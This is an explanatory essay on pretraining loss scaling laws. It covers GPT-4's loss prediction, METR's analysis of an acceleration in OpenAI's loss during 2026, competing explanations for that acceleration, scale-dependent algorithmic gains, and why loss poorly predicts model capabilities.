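Developers use loss laws for two different forecasts. The first is the loss of the next model if they keep the same recipe (the architecture, data, tokenizer, optimizer and schedule) and only add compute. The second is how fast the industry's models will improve over several years, while every part of the recipe changes. A fitted law is designed for the first forecast, and helps with the second only if the changes in recipe also follow a predictable trend.

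### The next run of a fixed recipe

The best-known forecast for a fixed recipe concerns GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes how it predicted the model's final loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. The team trained smaller models with the same method, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L(C) = a·C^b + c

where c is the loss floor. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run itself, and the final loss came out very close to it. By comparison, extending the data-parallel line from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters is a 17-fold extrapolation in compute, and it missed by 3.3%. OpenAI published neither the constants nor GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can repeat the fit.

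OpenAI still measures its models this way. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the company's researchers, they consider their own codebase their best held-out text because they know it is not public.

Adding compute to a fixed recipe brings diminishing returns. With Kaplan's compute exponent of −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 = 0.89, so each reduction is smaller than the last. The table starts from a loss of 2.00. Its last column uses the fit to the data-parallel losses with a floor of 1.0, where the exponent of −0.148 for model size becomes −0.074 for compute.

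| Compute | Loss, no floor | Loss, floor of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10× | 1.78 | 1.84 |
| 100× | 1.59 | 1.71 |
| 1,000× | 1.42 | 1.60 |

If compute grew fourfold every year, the loss would fall by 6.7% a year under the law without a floor. Starting from 2.00, it would fall by 0.13 in the first year. After ten years, both the loss and its yearly improvement would have halved. With a fixed recipe and steadily growing compute, a plot of loss against date therefore flattens, and a floor makes it flatten sooner.

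### OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's measured losses bend the other way. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of its base models, which have been pretrained on text but not trained further, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed loss as a measure that developers could share when setting safety standards. The chart shows log-perplexity in nats. Log-perplexity is another name for cross-entropy loss, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* explains (Raschka, 2026).

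According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that produced OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics about 0.76. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The losses are far below the 2 to 3 reported in the scaling studies, but those studies used web text and other tokenizers.

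Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to loss against release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

Under a fixed recipe, compute would have to grow extraordinarily fast to produce such a change. If the exponent of −0.05 applied to this code, a fall of 0.022 from a loss of 0.90 would take 1.6 times the compute, and a fall of 0.156 would take 45 times. OpenAI has not published the true exponent, but with any fixed exponent, the logarithm of compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast for the larger fall, and a loss floor would raise that number.

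The ratio of seven is uncertain, and METR puts it between four and ten depending on how the trend is fitted (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The later slope is fitted to about nine months of models, and the earlier slope averages two different periods. Most of the early improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Starting the earlier line at GPT-4 would make its slope flatter and the acceleration larger.

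Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. If the new tokens were 2% longer on average, the loss per token would rise by about 2%, or 0.018, for an equally good model. That increase could hide some progress before 2026, but it would not explain the drop that year unless the tokenizer changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Every model predicts the same code, so much of the sampling error should cancel in a comparison between two models.

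### Explanations for the acceleration

One explanation is that OpenAI found better training methods, so each unit of compute now lowers the loss further. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of METR, who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If AI systems are speeding up that research, the faster pace could continue. Pachocki expects a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that AI would contribute to the discoveries.

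gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once, in a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud in similar terms, and it appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. The company also had more computing power than its earlier runs had used, so it could quickly train several larger models in succession. Spud and GPT-6.2 are five to six months apart by gw's estimate, enough time for a large run of three to four months. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

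Anthropic's losses give gw's account some support. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on December 4. Techkoll reports that METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Some of OpenAI's acceleration is therefore probably catching up. But Anthropic seems to have sped up too, so a backlog at one company is unlikely to be the full explanation. The two companies use different text, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

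Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is chosen. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. The table shows how long the loss would take to fall from 0.76 to that range at three constant rates.

| Assumption | Fall per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of 2026 continues | 0.156 | 5 to 6 months |
| The average pace since GPT-4 | about 0.04 | 1.5 to 2 years |
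| The earlier pace returns | 0.022 | 2.7 to 3.6 years |

If OpenAI has mostly worked through a backlog, the average rate since GPT-4 is the better guide, because it spreads the gains over the years when researchers made them. If research has become faster, the average rate is too slow. The losses of the next few models will help us tell which is the case.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, to show how much of the improvement comes from larger runs. More compute would explain all of the gain in models on the old recipe's curve, but only part of the gain in models below it, where better methods would explain the rest.

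### Improvements that grow with scale

Compute and methods are hard to separate even with such a plot, because some methods help more as compute grows. Suppose a new method makes training g times as efficient, so that a run with compute C reaches the loss that used to take g·C. The law then becomes

L = E + A·(g·C)^α = E + (A·g^α)·C^α

If g is the same at every scale, only the prefactor changes. On a log-log plot of L − E against C, the new line runs parallel to the old one. But if g grows with compute as g₀·C^s, the law is

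L = E + (A·g₀^α)·C^(α·(1 + s))

and the exponent changes too. The new line is steeper, so the advantage grows with every increase in compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A power law through these two points has s = 0.11, which would change an exponent of −0.050 to −0.056. If the loss law has no floor, the design would lower the loss by 0.5% at 10²⁰ operations and by 6.7% at 10²⁵.

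A small experiment can therefore lead a developer to reject a good method. If the same power law held below 10²⁰ operations, the design would make models worse below about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough compute to train a model of about 600 million parameters, and many of the studies described earlier used only smaller models. Comparing recipes at one small size and assuming their lines are parallel would give the wrong answer. Fitting a separate law to each recipe over a wide range can reveal the difference in slope.

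The same effect makes progress harder to measure. Davidson guesses that companies compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous year's methods. In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company had used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods might have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the reported gain appears only because the company tripled its compute.

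Davidson asks whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could cause explosive progress without more hardware. The smaller figure is the relevant one here, because compute would be nearly fixed. He concludes that the correction is modest if companies measure their gains every few months, because compute grows little in between. The correction would be much larger if they credited a method with all the benefit it had gained over years of scaling.

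In OpenAI's record, the backlog and the extra compute may therefore have reinforced each other. Methods that researchers developed while pretraining had stalled may have helped little at the old scale and much more at the new one. If so, how much of the improvement is credited to compute and how much to algorithms depends on which change is counted first.

### Why a loss forecast is not a forecast of abilities

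Even a perfect forecast of loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems and following instructions. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be just after pretraining, but does not depend on this later training.

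His examples, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, pair the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, an index of general capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss as each other but scored 130, 133 and 140.

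Loss and measured capability also changed pace at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes that change to OpenAI's models and the arrival of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in pace.

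Techkoll summarizes an explanation that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed in a research note of December 5, 2026. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Getting better at the second can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. Both capability indices let models use output flexibly, so they reflect both kinds of progress, while loss reflects only the first. The balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models, which could explain why the trends broke at different dates.

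METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If the loss began to fall faster while the indices kept a steady pace in 2026, gains from the use of output tokens probably slowed at the same time. A good check would be to test all the models with the same small limit on output tokens, because the break in the loss trend should then also appear in the scores.

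Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* reports a related result for the earlier break. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. Reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and the computing power used to produce answers all increased within the same few months, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

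Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that roughly half of the progress in reasoning models with public weights came without any improvement in loss. Among these models, ECI scores at a fixed base-model loss rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data, but he is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

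A capable model can also have a very poor loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still do almost any task, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

To forecast an ability, developers have to fit a curve to measurements of that ability. For GPT-4, OpenAI also predicted the success rate on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The average negative logarithm of the success rate followed a power law in compute, and the predictions were accurate for most groups of problems. But on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a decision by its expected value or by its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4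 reversed that trend.
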